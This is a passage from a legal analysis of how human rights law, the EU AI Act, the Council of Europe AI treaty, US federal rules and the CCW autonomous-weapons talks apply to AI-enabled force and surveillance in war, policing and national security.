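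Human rights bodies have tended to side with the minority. In the Guerrero case, Colombian police lay in wait at a house in Bogotá and shot unarmed people they took for guerrillas. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of the right to life, partly because the police gave no warning and no chance to surrender. In Hamiyet Kaplan and others v. Turkey (2005), members of the Kurdish armed group PKK had used weapons, but the European Court of Human Rights still found a violation because the security forces had no non-lethal weapons or training in non-lethal arrest. The same reasoning could count against a government that had only an explosive drone over a town.

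The ICRC has not chosen between the positions on the lone fighter. For places where fighters and civilians mix, it proposes applying the law of war and police rules in parallel. If fighters hide in a rioting crowd, soldiers may attack the fighters under the law of war but must follow police rules toward the rioters. If soldiers cannot tell the two groups apart, it may be appropriate to follow police rules toward everyone.

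A soldier can switch rules as he moves from one group of people to another, but an autonomous weapon keeps the rules its user set at launch. If a drone follows a man from a contested village into a quiet town, the law governing its use of force may change in flight from the rules of armed conflict to police rules. Software can enforce a boundary on a map, but which rules apply depends on how firmly the state controls the area, how intense the fighting is and whether enemy reinforcements are near. Brehm concludes that people must keep enough control to determine in time which rules apply and to adapt the operation. Because a killing can't be undone, police rules are the safer default where people lack that control.

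The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, set out how the right to life applies in war in General Comment 36 (2019). It takes the usual view that the law of war helps to decide which killings are arbitrary, and adds that states should, in general, disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. The Committee also says that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or peace, unless they have established that such use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state. General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, allows no such exception for police, who must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly. Both comments are authoritative, but they do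 not bind states as a court judgment would.

### How the European Court has judged security operations

The European Convention on Human Rights permits killing only where force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The list does not include attacking an enemy, so the European Court has had to fit military operations into a rule that allows killing only as an exception.

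McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British special forces shot dead in Gibraltar in March 1988. The soldiers believed they had planted a car bomb and could detonate it by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator, and the car they had parked held no bomb. The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, so the shooting itself did not breach the Convention. They still found, by ten votes to nine, that the authorities had violated it in how they planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had made too little allowance for errors in their intelligence, and had sent soldiers whose training led them to shoot to kill automatically.

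Under this judgment, if a system reports the 90 per cent match to an armed team as a confirmed identity, the team may be blameless and the state still liable. If the machine itself fires, it has no honest belief to excuse a mistake, so the state would have to rely on the belief of the person who activated it and show good reasons for that belief, such as test results from similar conditions.

Isayeva v. Russia (2005) involved something much closer to a war. In February 2000 Chechen fighters entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and the Russian military dropped heavy bombs on it while civilians were still there. Zara Isayeva's son and three of her nieces died as the family tried to leave. Russia had not treated the fighting as a war. It had neither declared an emergency nor derogated (used the Convention's procedure for suspending some duties), so the judges applied the ordinary standard, the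 one for a police force. They accepted that Russia might need military aircraft against the insurgents, but held that it had not planned or carried out the operation with the necessary care for civilian lives. Dropping heavy bombs on a village with civilians in it would probably have broken the law of war too, so the choice of standard may not have decided the case.

Georgia v. Russia (II) (2021) then reduced protection. A state owes Convention duties only to people within its jurisdiction, and the judges held that people caught in the active fighting of the five-day war of August 2008 were outside Russia's, because fighting "in a context of chaos" means that nobody controls the area. Russia still had to investigate deaths from that phase. The judgment had the odd result that a state answered fully for a careless arrest but not for a careless bombardment abroad.

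In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights largely removed this exemption for Russia's attacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2022. The judges found that extensive, strategically planned attacks were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos", and that Russia, by planning and carrying them out, had exercised authority and control over the people they affected. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, notes that France and the United Kingdom had urged the Court to keep the exemption, and that Britain feared unbounded scrutiny of battlefield decisions. The judges also held that the law of war never completely excludes human rights guarantees, and that the Court should interpret the two in harmony as far as possible.

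Part of the case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The missile came from a Buk-TELAR, a mobile launcher that Russia had supplied. On its own, the launcher's radar could positively identify only Russian military aircraft as friends, and it labelled everything else a foe, including airliners. The judges held that using the launcher without another way of identifying aircraft broke the rules on distinction and precautions, and so violated the right to life. They did not decide whether an honest and reasonable mistake could excuse an attack, because Russia had refused to give information about the crew and they inferred from this that no one had checked the target.

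The launcher was a crude classifier with two labels, neither of them for civilians. The ruling suggests that a state can break the law by deploying such a system without a further check, even if its crew sincerely trusts the label. It also suggests that judges may draw unfavorable conclusions about a government that keeps secret how its targeting software works.

The judgment widens protection in active fighting compared with 2021. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) describes it as removing barriers that had shielded battlefield conduct, and Khachatryan thinks it closes the loophole for sustained, organised attacks. The reasoning may not extend to isolated strikes, however, because the judges relied on a campaign to take territory and remove it from Ukraine's control. A government that sends one drone to kill one suspect abroad, without seeking to hold territory, could still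 argue that the suspect was never within its jurisdiction. Under the broader test in General Comment 36, a state owes the duty to people abroad whose lives its activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

The protection itself could still become weaker. In Isayeva, the European Court of Human Rights measured a military operation mainly by police standards. In 2025 it read the right to life together with the law of war and acknowledged that the two might conflict where the law of war permits a killing. It did not have to resolve the conflict because the attack on MH17 was unlawful under both. A case about the killing of a sleeping fighter, which the law of war generally permits, would force it to choose. If it deferred to the law of war, more victims of armed conflict could bring claims, but fewer of the fighters among them would win.

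The argument about jurisdiction matters less for violence inside a state's own borders, because a state normally has jurisdiction over its whole territory. Isayeva remains the closer precedent for an army that uses AI against insurgents at home. The new ruling does not help the victims of the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because the Court can judge Russia only for events up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

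### Six human rights duties, and two replies

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would breach at least six duties under human rights law, in war as well as in peace. On the right to life, it doubts that software can read people or persuade them to surrender, and says that software could not weigh how much force a threat justifies. The doubt about persuasion has become the most outdated, because AI systems now hold fluent spoken conversations. People may also not know how to act in front of an armed machine, which may mistake their fear for aggression, and this related concern has held up better.

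The right to peaceful assembly raises similar but harder problems. Protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a person who hits someone may be defending himself. Human Rights Watch adds that the mere existence of AI-enabled weapons could keep people from protesting. This effect does not depend on the weapons' accuracy and would probably be strongest where citizens already fear the police.

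The dignity argument is that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle because a machine cannot understand the value of a life and reduces its target to data points. An artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either, so the objection must concern the decision to kill, and a person does decide to activate the weapon. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, makes a narrower argument that avoids this difficulty. He accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be able to meet the requirements of human rights law, but thinks that their regular use in policing, where force involves complex value judgements, would still violate dignity. His argument would apply even to weapons that performed perfectly in tests, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that dignity is mainly a matter of not killing people by mistake.

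The remaining duties concern discrimination, privacy and remedy. Biased training data could make a system more likely to classify people of colour or people with disabilities as threats. Testing can reveal such bias, and the fair comparison is with officers, who have biases too. Human Rights Watch says that building and running AI-based systems would probably require mass surveillance. This is a serious objection to the weapon that matches faces, but it applies equally to the same cameras without a weapon and hardly at all to a simple motion sensor.

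On remedy, it warns of an accountability gap, because prosecutors may find nobody who intended or could foresee what an opaque system did. McCann partly fills this gap, since a state can be liable for bad planning even when no individual is guilty. Individuals can sometimes be held responsible too. In Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany (2001), the European Court upheld the convictions of three East German leaders over deaths at the border between the two German states, and condemned the mines and automatic-fire devices there for their automatic and indiscriminate effect. But those devices did what their makers intended. Prosecution is harder when a learning system kills the wrong person and nobody intended it, so the accountability gap remains in such cases.

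One reply is that machines might be more restrained than frightened officers. Human Rights Watch concedes that they would not act out of fear or anger, but adds that they would also lack the natural human reluctance to kill. The law gives the reply some support, because officers often justify a shooting by the danger to themselves, and a robot has no life to defend. It could wait until a suspect threatened a person, since the state would lose only equipment if he shot the robot.

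But this advantage comes from keeping officers out of danger, and a remotely controlled robot does that too. Its operator can also wait and reconsider from a safe room. Defenders of letting the machine decide for itself need evidence that it makes fewer wrong decisions than a remote operator in similar encounters. They also have to count errors across the whole fleet, because a software fault, unlike a frightened officer's mistake, can recur in every unit that runs it.

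The other reply is that less-lethal systems differ because a machine that fires pepper spray or an electric shock does not normally kill. The rule that reserves lethal force for protecting life therefore does not apply in the same way, and many injuries caused by mistake heal. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) rejects the distinction. It argues that police must keep reassessing whether any force is necessary, which a system with fixed instructions cannot do. It adds that a system that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour would act unpredictably, and so escape meaningful human control.

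Amnesty is right that necessity governs all force and that weapons police call less lethal sometimes kill. Its dilemma is less convincing, because human officers also adapt in ways nobody can fully predict, and the amount of unpredictability we can tolerate depends partly on the harm a mistake can do. A robot that blocks a corridor, or a gate that closes when someone approaches, is easy to defend because it applies little force. A machine that sprays a crowd without a human decision is harder to defend, because it would hurt peaceful people for standing near violent ones.

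## What AI laws exclude in the name of defence and national security

Human rights law binds a state whatever software it uses, but it lacks the detailed rules that AI laws have on how to test a face-matching program or where to register it. The most important AI laws here are the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty, and the instructions that the American government gives its own agencies. All three exclude defence and national security, but they define the exclusion differently. The AI Act's exclusion depends on the purpose of a use, the treaty's on the interest that a state is protecting, and the main American rule's on the kind of computer system. None depends on whether there is an armed conflict, so a finding that a country is in a civil war does not by itself stop any of these laws from applying.

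### Exclusive purpose in the AI Act

The exclusion is in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Its first paragraph preserves the member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Negotiators settled this text in the final stage of the talks on the Act, according to Verfassungsblog.

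The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrower than some critics imply. If an intelligence service uses one program both to find foreign spies and to help the police catch burglars, the burglary work does not qualify. The phrase "in so far" lets a lawyer separate the program's uses, so the Act can cover the burglary work while the search for spies stays exempt. The exemption does not depend on who uses the program. It covers a private contractor that sorts phone records for an intelligence service, but not work the service does that is unrelated to national security.

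Recital 24, a non-binding guide to reading the article, deals with systems that change hands. If a company sells face-matching software to an army for guarding its bases, the Act does not apply. If a police force later uses the same software to look for burglars, the Act applies, and the police must make sure that the software complies. If the company offers the software to both armies and police forces from the start, it must comply for both, although the army's use is exempt from the Act's duties. According to the last part of the recital, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, a product sold for civilian or police work falls outside the Act when someone uses it for defence or national security.

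On paper, a police force cannot use an army's exemption, but it is harder to stop a government from relabelling a police program as defence or national security. A government that relies on the exclusion does not have to notify a regulator or give reasons, so the authority that supervises police software may never learn that a minister has removed a program from its oversight. The only safeguard in the text is that the exclusion covers systems used "exclusively" for those purposes, and nobody can challenge a program on that ground without knowing it exists.

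### Lighter rules for police inside the Act

The Act does cover the police. Its definition of law enforcement includes any body that a state entrusts with preventing or investigating crime, or with guarding against threats to public security. The Act would therefore also cover soldiers sent to police a riot. It classes many police tools as "high-risk", including software that identifies people at a distance or judges the reliability of evidence. Makers of such systems must manage the risks, check the training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

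The strictest rule is in Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), as the Act is formally known. It forbids police to identify people live and at a distance, by face or other bodily features, in places open to the public. There are exceptions for three objectives:

- Finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people.
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
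- Finding or identifying a suspect in an offence on a list of serious crimes, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, police may look only for specific people, and only in a country that has passed a law allowing the exception. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

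The rule is closer to a licensing system than to a ban, but the licence is fairly narrow for ordinary crime. It covers crimes such as murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but not breaking a window or blocking a road. The terrorism exception is much wider, because the threat need only be "foreseeable", not imminent. A government that describes a protest movement as a breeding ground for terrorists could try to apply the exception to a whole season of marches, and the main obstacle would be the judge who approves each use.

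Article 46 relaxes a different rule, which requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's technical requirements) before it goes into service. For exceptional reasons of public security, a national authority can allow a system into service for a limited time before it has passed. In an urgent case the police can start using the system without prior permission and request permission during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its outputs, but by then officers may already have searched or arrested someone because of them.

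Most entries in the EU's database of high-risk systems will be public, but Article 49(4) puts those for policing, migration and border control in a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Suppliers also leave out of this section the short description of the data a system uses and how it works. If a supplier decides that its police tool is not high-risk, it does not have to enter its reasons.

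Secrecy can justify closing the section to the public, but it hardly explains the missing entries, because only regulators can read the closed section. The best argument for omitting them is that a theft of the database would expose the methods of every police force in the EU. Regulators can still demand the full technical file from a supplier, but good entries in the register would help them decide which files to demand.

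### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It did not change the exclusion in Article 2(3), the exceptions for live face recognition, or Articles 46 and 49. Its main effect for police is to delay the start of the duties for high-risk police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors.

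*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, says it is misleading to call them simply a delay, because they rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibitions. That is right about live face recognition, where the ban has applied since February 2025. It is less reassuring about other police uses of AI, because most of the rules on them had not yet begun to apply.

Systems in service before December 2027 are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design is unchanged. The exemption covers every copy of a model, so a company that sells its first copy of a face-matching product in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product to police forces in 2029 without meeting the new duties. The amending regulation leaves open whether a first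 sale to an army, which is outside the Act, would count as that first copy. If it did, a military sale could give a police product more than two years of exemption.

From 2 December 2026, the new prohibitions cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception for the authorities where national law allows the material, and the regulation's preamble gives the investigation of crime as an example. This exception is easy to defend because investigators may need such material to catch offenders. It also shows that an exception for police can specify the task it covers.

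The amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, powers to inspect and fine the makers of certain systems built on general-purpose models, but these powers largely exclude police and border authorities that provide their own systems. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, must now request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the supplier or user if necessary. They keep any right they have under other laws to ask the police directly.

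### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, which includes the European Court of Human Rights, is separate from the EU and has more members. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to assess the risks of AI systems, keep records that let people challenge decisions, and provide remedies. States have much freedom in how they meet these requirements, so even with no exclusions the convention would constrain them less than the AI Act.

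The Convention treats national defence and national security differently. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the treaty's scope without conditions. The exception for national security in Article 3(2) is less absolute. A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions.

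An intelligence service can therefore come under the treaty if its government chooses, and a government that keeps it out still accepts the understanding about human rights. How much that adds is debatable, since the state already had those duties under other treaties and "with the understanding that" is softer than "provided that". Lawyers could still argue that a government which uses AI to spy unlawfully on an opposition party has broken the terms of the exemption, and so must also meet the treaty's duties on records and remedies. They could not argue this about an army, because the defence clause sets no terms.

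The Convention covers ordinary policing. According to its explanatory report, this includes the prevention and prosecution of crime, and threats to public security, as long as no national security interest is at stake. Coverage still depends on whether an activity is labelled a matter of national security.

The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Those outside Europe include Canada, Japan and Israel. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three by member states of the Council of Europe, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but it is not a member state and so does not count towards the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU. Even when the treaty is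 in force, the EU's ratification will have little effect on European intelligence services, because national security is the responsibility of the EU's member states. Each state would have to ratify the treaty and then choose to include its own services.

### The American federal rules

The American rules bind federal agencies and come from the executive branch, which can replace them without a vote in Congress. The main civilian rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep a human accountable and give affected people a way to appeal. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the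 system.

The memorandum does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, an older legal category from American information security law. The category covers computer systems that agencies use for intelligence work, code-breaking, or commanding military forces or weapons, and other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but not routine office software. The memorandum therefore applies to an army's payroll program but not to its targeting program. In an agency that is both a police force and part of the intelligence community, such as the FBI, the memorandum could apply to a face-matching tool in one system but not to the same tool in another.

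Agencies can also avoid a requirement through a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular use after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. This is close to a self-judging exception, because the agency decides for itself whether the waiver is necessary. But the agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary, which gives journalists and Congress a record to follow. Exempting a national security system creates no such record, so a generous waiver may be better for accountability than a full exclusion.

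The memorandum does not cover state and local forces, which do most American policing. Only some states and cities have their own rules on face recognition.

Until June 2026 the exempt systems had their own rules. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 (archived by the American Presidency Project) directed the government to develop safeguards for its own use of AI and to protect human rights, civil liberties and privacy. A companion framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required testing and human oversight for others, but it too allowed waivers.

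That framework is no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. It forbids the use of AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. These are real commitments, but the ban on unlawful surveillance adds no limits beyond existing law, and the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

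It also ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September 2026, along with a classified annex. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If officials follow that instruction, civilian standards could extend to the exempt systems. But no such policy appears to be public, and nobody outside the government will be able to check the annex.

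Observers disagree about the direction of the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum pays lip service to rights while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, as a more cautious and custodial stance than the administration took in 2025. Both can be right, because the government is paying closer attention to whether AI systems are secure and controllable but has removed the published list of things its agencies may not do with them. The list was worth more than this attention to people whom such a system wrongly picks out.

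Companies sometimes restrict what customers may do with their AI models, including uses that the law does not restrict. The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which national security missions depend. The government's reason is sensible, since an army needs its tools to keep working during a battle. But the requirement also removes a safeguard in the area where legal checks are weakest.

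Autonomous weapons have a separate rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It has no exception for weapons the military uses at home, but it does not bind police forces or cover software that only recommends targets to people.

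The June memorandum also ordered an update of the directive, with the same 90-day deadline. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. The revised directive does not seem to have been published either. Whatever it contains, the department itself writes and interprets the directive and can waive it.

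### One camera system under three labels

Law enforcement, public security and national security overlap, and one system can fall under all three in a day. Suppose a government installs cameras around a city square and connects them to software that compares every face with a list. On Saturday several thousand people come to protest against a new law.

If the police run the system to catch offenders, that counts as law enforcement. In an EU country, they may not scan the crowd live unless an exception applies, and a protest is not an exception. They could ask a judge for permission to look for a named man wanted for murder, but they could not look for whoever painted slogans on the parliament last week.

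If the police store video of a protest and search it two days later, the use is no longer live and the ban does not apply, though the delay may matter little to a protester who is identified. From December 2027, the Act will require approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours for such searches, except for the initial identification of a suspect based on facts tied directly to an offence, and will forbid untargeted searches. Until then, the police must follow national law and the EU's data protection law for police, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

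If officials instead call the operation a public security measure to keep the crowd safe, this makes almost no difference under the Act, because its definition of law enforcement includes guarding against threats to public security. If anything, the label helps the police, since Article 46 makes public security a ground for starting a system early. A private company that runs the cameras for its own purposes, such as keeping banned football fans out of a stadium on the square, is not enforcing the law, so the ban on live identification does not apply to it. General data protection law already applies, and the rules for high-risk systems will.

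The third label is national security. The interior ministry says that foreign agents are steering the protest, and the intelligence service takes over the cameras. If the purpose is exclusively national security, the ban no longer applies, even though the cameras, the software and the faces are the same. The requirements for a judge's approval, an assessment and an entry in the register no longer apply either.

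The Act itself gives a good reason not to treat every frightening threat as a matter of national security. Its exceptions for live face recognition include the threat of a terrorist attack. If all counter-terrorism were national security, the Act would not apply to it and this exception would have little use. So the lawmakers must have thought that at least some counter-terrorism is police work and needs a judge's approval. The EU's Court of Justice also treats national security as narrower than fighting crime, and EU law still applies when a government obliges private firms to help, as Verfassungsblog points out.

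The boundary is hard to apply because the facts often fit both sides. A man who plans a bombing is both committing a crime and threatening the state. Some agencies, including the security services of Denmark and Sweden and the FBI, have both police and intelligence tasks. The American memorandum of June 2026 defines the "national security enterprise" to include any agency that serves "a national security role". It is addressed to the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security as well as to the military.

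The hardest case is one in which the intelligence service passes a result to the police. The service scans the square, identifies a student who organised the march, and gives her name to the police, who arrest her for an unrelated unpaid fine. The service used the system for its own purpose, and the police never used it. A strict reading of "exclusively" would bring the scan back under the Act, because its result served an ordinary arrest. A looser reading would treat the name as an ordinary tip and leave the scan outside the Act. The looser reading is worse because it would make the ban easy to avoid, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

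The Council of Europe treaty would cover the same system if it were used for police work, but coverage would be optional if it were used for national security. In the United States, matching faces in a crowd would normally count as high-impact if a federal agency used the result to detain people, but not if the software were part of a national security system. A city police department would have no federal AI rule to follow.

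### Who is covered

The table shows how these instruments apply to five users of AI. "None" means that the instrument places no AI-specific duty on that user, and the last column lists the general law that still applies. The Council of Europe column covers states that have ratified the treaty, once it is in force.

| User | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | US federal rules | General law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
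| Army in an interstate war | None | None | Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons; no public rule for other military systems | Law of war; human rights law |
| Army in an internal conflict | None for purely military or security purposes | None if the matter is national defence; optional if national security | As in an interstate war | Law of war for internal conflicts; human rights law |
| Army during unrest | Police rules | Applies, unless national security is at stake | M-25-21, except for national security systems; Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons | Human rights law, including the law-enforcement standard |
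| Police | Applies, with lighter rules; most start in December 2027 | Applies, unless national security is at stake | M-25-21 for federal police, with waivers; none for state and local police | Human rights law; data protection and criminal procedure law |
| Intelligence service | None for national security work; police rules for other policing | Optional | No public rule for national security systems; M-25-21 in part for others | Human rights law, above all the right to privacy; surveillance statutes |

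The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty exempt nearly the same activities, so ratifying the treaty would fill few of the gaps in the Act. Neither covers an army at war, and neither has to cover an intelligence service. An army in an internal conflict is in almost the same position as one fighting another state. The treaty's looser clause on national security helps only if the government calls its campaign a security matter instead of defence. The gaps in the United States are slightly different, because the military has a rule for weapons that choose their own targets but no public rule for a program that ranks people for a human to strike.

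General law in these areas regulates outcomes more strongly than software. Armies must still follow the law of war when they attack, and many must review new weapons, though decision-support software is arguably not a weapon. Intelligence services must respect the right to privacy and follow national surveillance laws, some of which require a judge's warrant. EU data protection law adds little protection because it also excludes national security.

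Human rights law can limit the use of face recognition even without an AI statute. In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from images on social media, probably with face-recognition software, and appear to have used live cameras in the metro to find and arrest him some days later. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It accepted that he could not prove the police had used the software, since they had no duty to record its use, and inferred it from how quickly they found him. The case is a strong precedent for protesters, but it took almost four years and concerned a man who knew he had been arrested. Someone whom a system only puts on a watch list may never complain, because she does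 not know she is on it.

A government can also avoid two sets of rules at once through the label it gives a campaign. If it admits that it is fighting an internal armed conflict, the law of war applies, including duties to captured fighters and the risk of war crimes trials. If it calls the campaign policing, the AI Act applies in EU countries. If it denies that there is a conflict and calls the campaign national security, it can avoid both, leaving only its duties under human rights law. Its officers would still have no right to shoot suspects on sight, but the software that selects those suspects could run for years without a test, a register entry or an outside check of its error rate.

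## Why the autonomous weapons talks cover armed conflict but not policing

States are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which applies to war. Its scope clause excludes riots and other unrest below the threshold of armed conflict. If the talks produce rules with the same scope, those rules will bind an army that sends an armed drone against rebels but not a police force that sends the same drone over a demonstration.

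### A treaty written for wars between states

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 as a framework. The bans and limits are in its protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Article 1 originally applied them only to wars between states and to wars of national liberation against colonial rule or foreign occupation. A state that had agreed not to drop napalm on a military target inside a foreign city could therefore still do so in its own cities without breaking that agreement, even in a civil war.

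This became hard to defend in the 1990s, when landmines were killing and maiming people mainly in internal conflicts. States extended the landmine protocol to those conflicts in 1996, and in December 2001 they amended Article 1 to extend the whole convention to them. The amendment uses the lower threshold of Common Article 3, so the rebels need not control any territory. It excludes internal disturbances in almost the same words as Additional Protocol II, and provides that nothing in the convention affects governments' responsibility to maintain law and order.

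Some parties to the CCW have never accepted the amendment, so for them a new protocol would cover internal conflicts only if its own text did. The amendment lets later protocols set their own scope, so states could write a protocol on autonomous weapons that covers policing, but they would have to agree on it by consensus. The mandate for the 2024–2026 talks, which the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) repeats, also tied the experts' work to the convention's objectives and purpose.

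A government that calls a war policing can deny that the weapons protocol applies. Human rights law would still forbid most of the killing, but the government would escape the protocol's more technical duties, such as testing a weapon in realistic conditions or limiting how long and how widely it can operate.

### What the December 2025 draft covered

The treaty's group of governmental experts worked from a rolling text, which the chair revised between sessions. In the version of 18 December 2025, the definition of an autonomous weapon began with "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", in square brackets because some states did not accept the phrase. The phrase might exclude police robots from the definition. Without it, the definition would cover any machine with the right capability, whoever owned it, including one that only injures people.

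A wider definition would not have achieved much, because the GGE on LAWS framed the prohibitions in terms of the law of war. The draft banned "in all circumstances" the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Suppose a sentry gun fires at anyone who carries a rifle inside a fenced area. An army might use it lawfully around a base in a region that civilians have left, so the ban would not cover it. If the police then installed it on the edge of a town where many people own hunting rifles, it would shoot people who threaten nobody. The draft's ban on attacking civilians would not clearly stop this either, since "attack" and "civilian" are terms of the law of war.

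Two passages were broader. One called for enough human judgement and control to comply with "international law, in particular IHL". The other recommended, but did not require, that states review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Human rights law is part of international law, so a lawyer reviewing the sentry gun who knew that the police would also use it should have considered the rules on policing. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants in an online meeting for observers in January wanted reviews, testing and training to be obligations. Some also asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people.

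### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of a session that formally closed on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for a preparatory meeting the following week. He described a definition "within the framework of the CCW" and a requirement of human control and judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

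If the report uses the same words as this summary, the requirement of human control narrowed between December and September. The new phrase can still cover human rights law, which also applies in armed conflict, but it excludes peacetime and therefore most policing.

The duty to review weapons seems to have become firmer. On the last day of the session, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that use the word "must". Turkey reads these paragraphs as restating existing duties. It also said that the references to human control create no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

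Supporters of a treaty were disappointed by the text but wanted to use it as a starting point for binding rules. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, but called the result a solid basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. A protocol that followed the text closely would still apply only to armed conflict.

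### The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people

Before the September session, the ICRC proposed two additions to the chair's draft report. One would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing and using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The target profile is the set of features the weapon looks for. States could still use a drone that looks for the shape of a tank, even if the tank has a crew inside, but not one that looks for human bodies or particular faces.

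The ICRC argues from the law of war that in almost any realistic battle it can imagine, autonomous weapons would risk hitting civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that the weapons may spread from armies to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better software could weaken the argument about battle but not the one about policing, where correctly identifying a person does not justify killing them.

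The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning but back in civilian service by the time the weapon finds it.

The December draft had contained a similar limit, though only as a recommendation. Under it, states "should" restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Since a person is not an object, this came close to recommending that states not target people with them. The draft report of July 2026 dropped the limit, and the ICRC wanted it back. The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions neither such a limit nor a ban on targeting people.

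### How such a ban would reach the police

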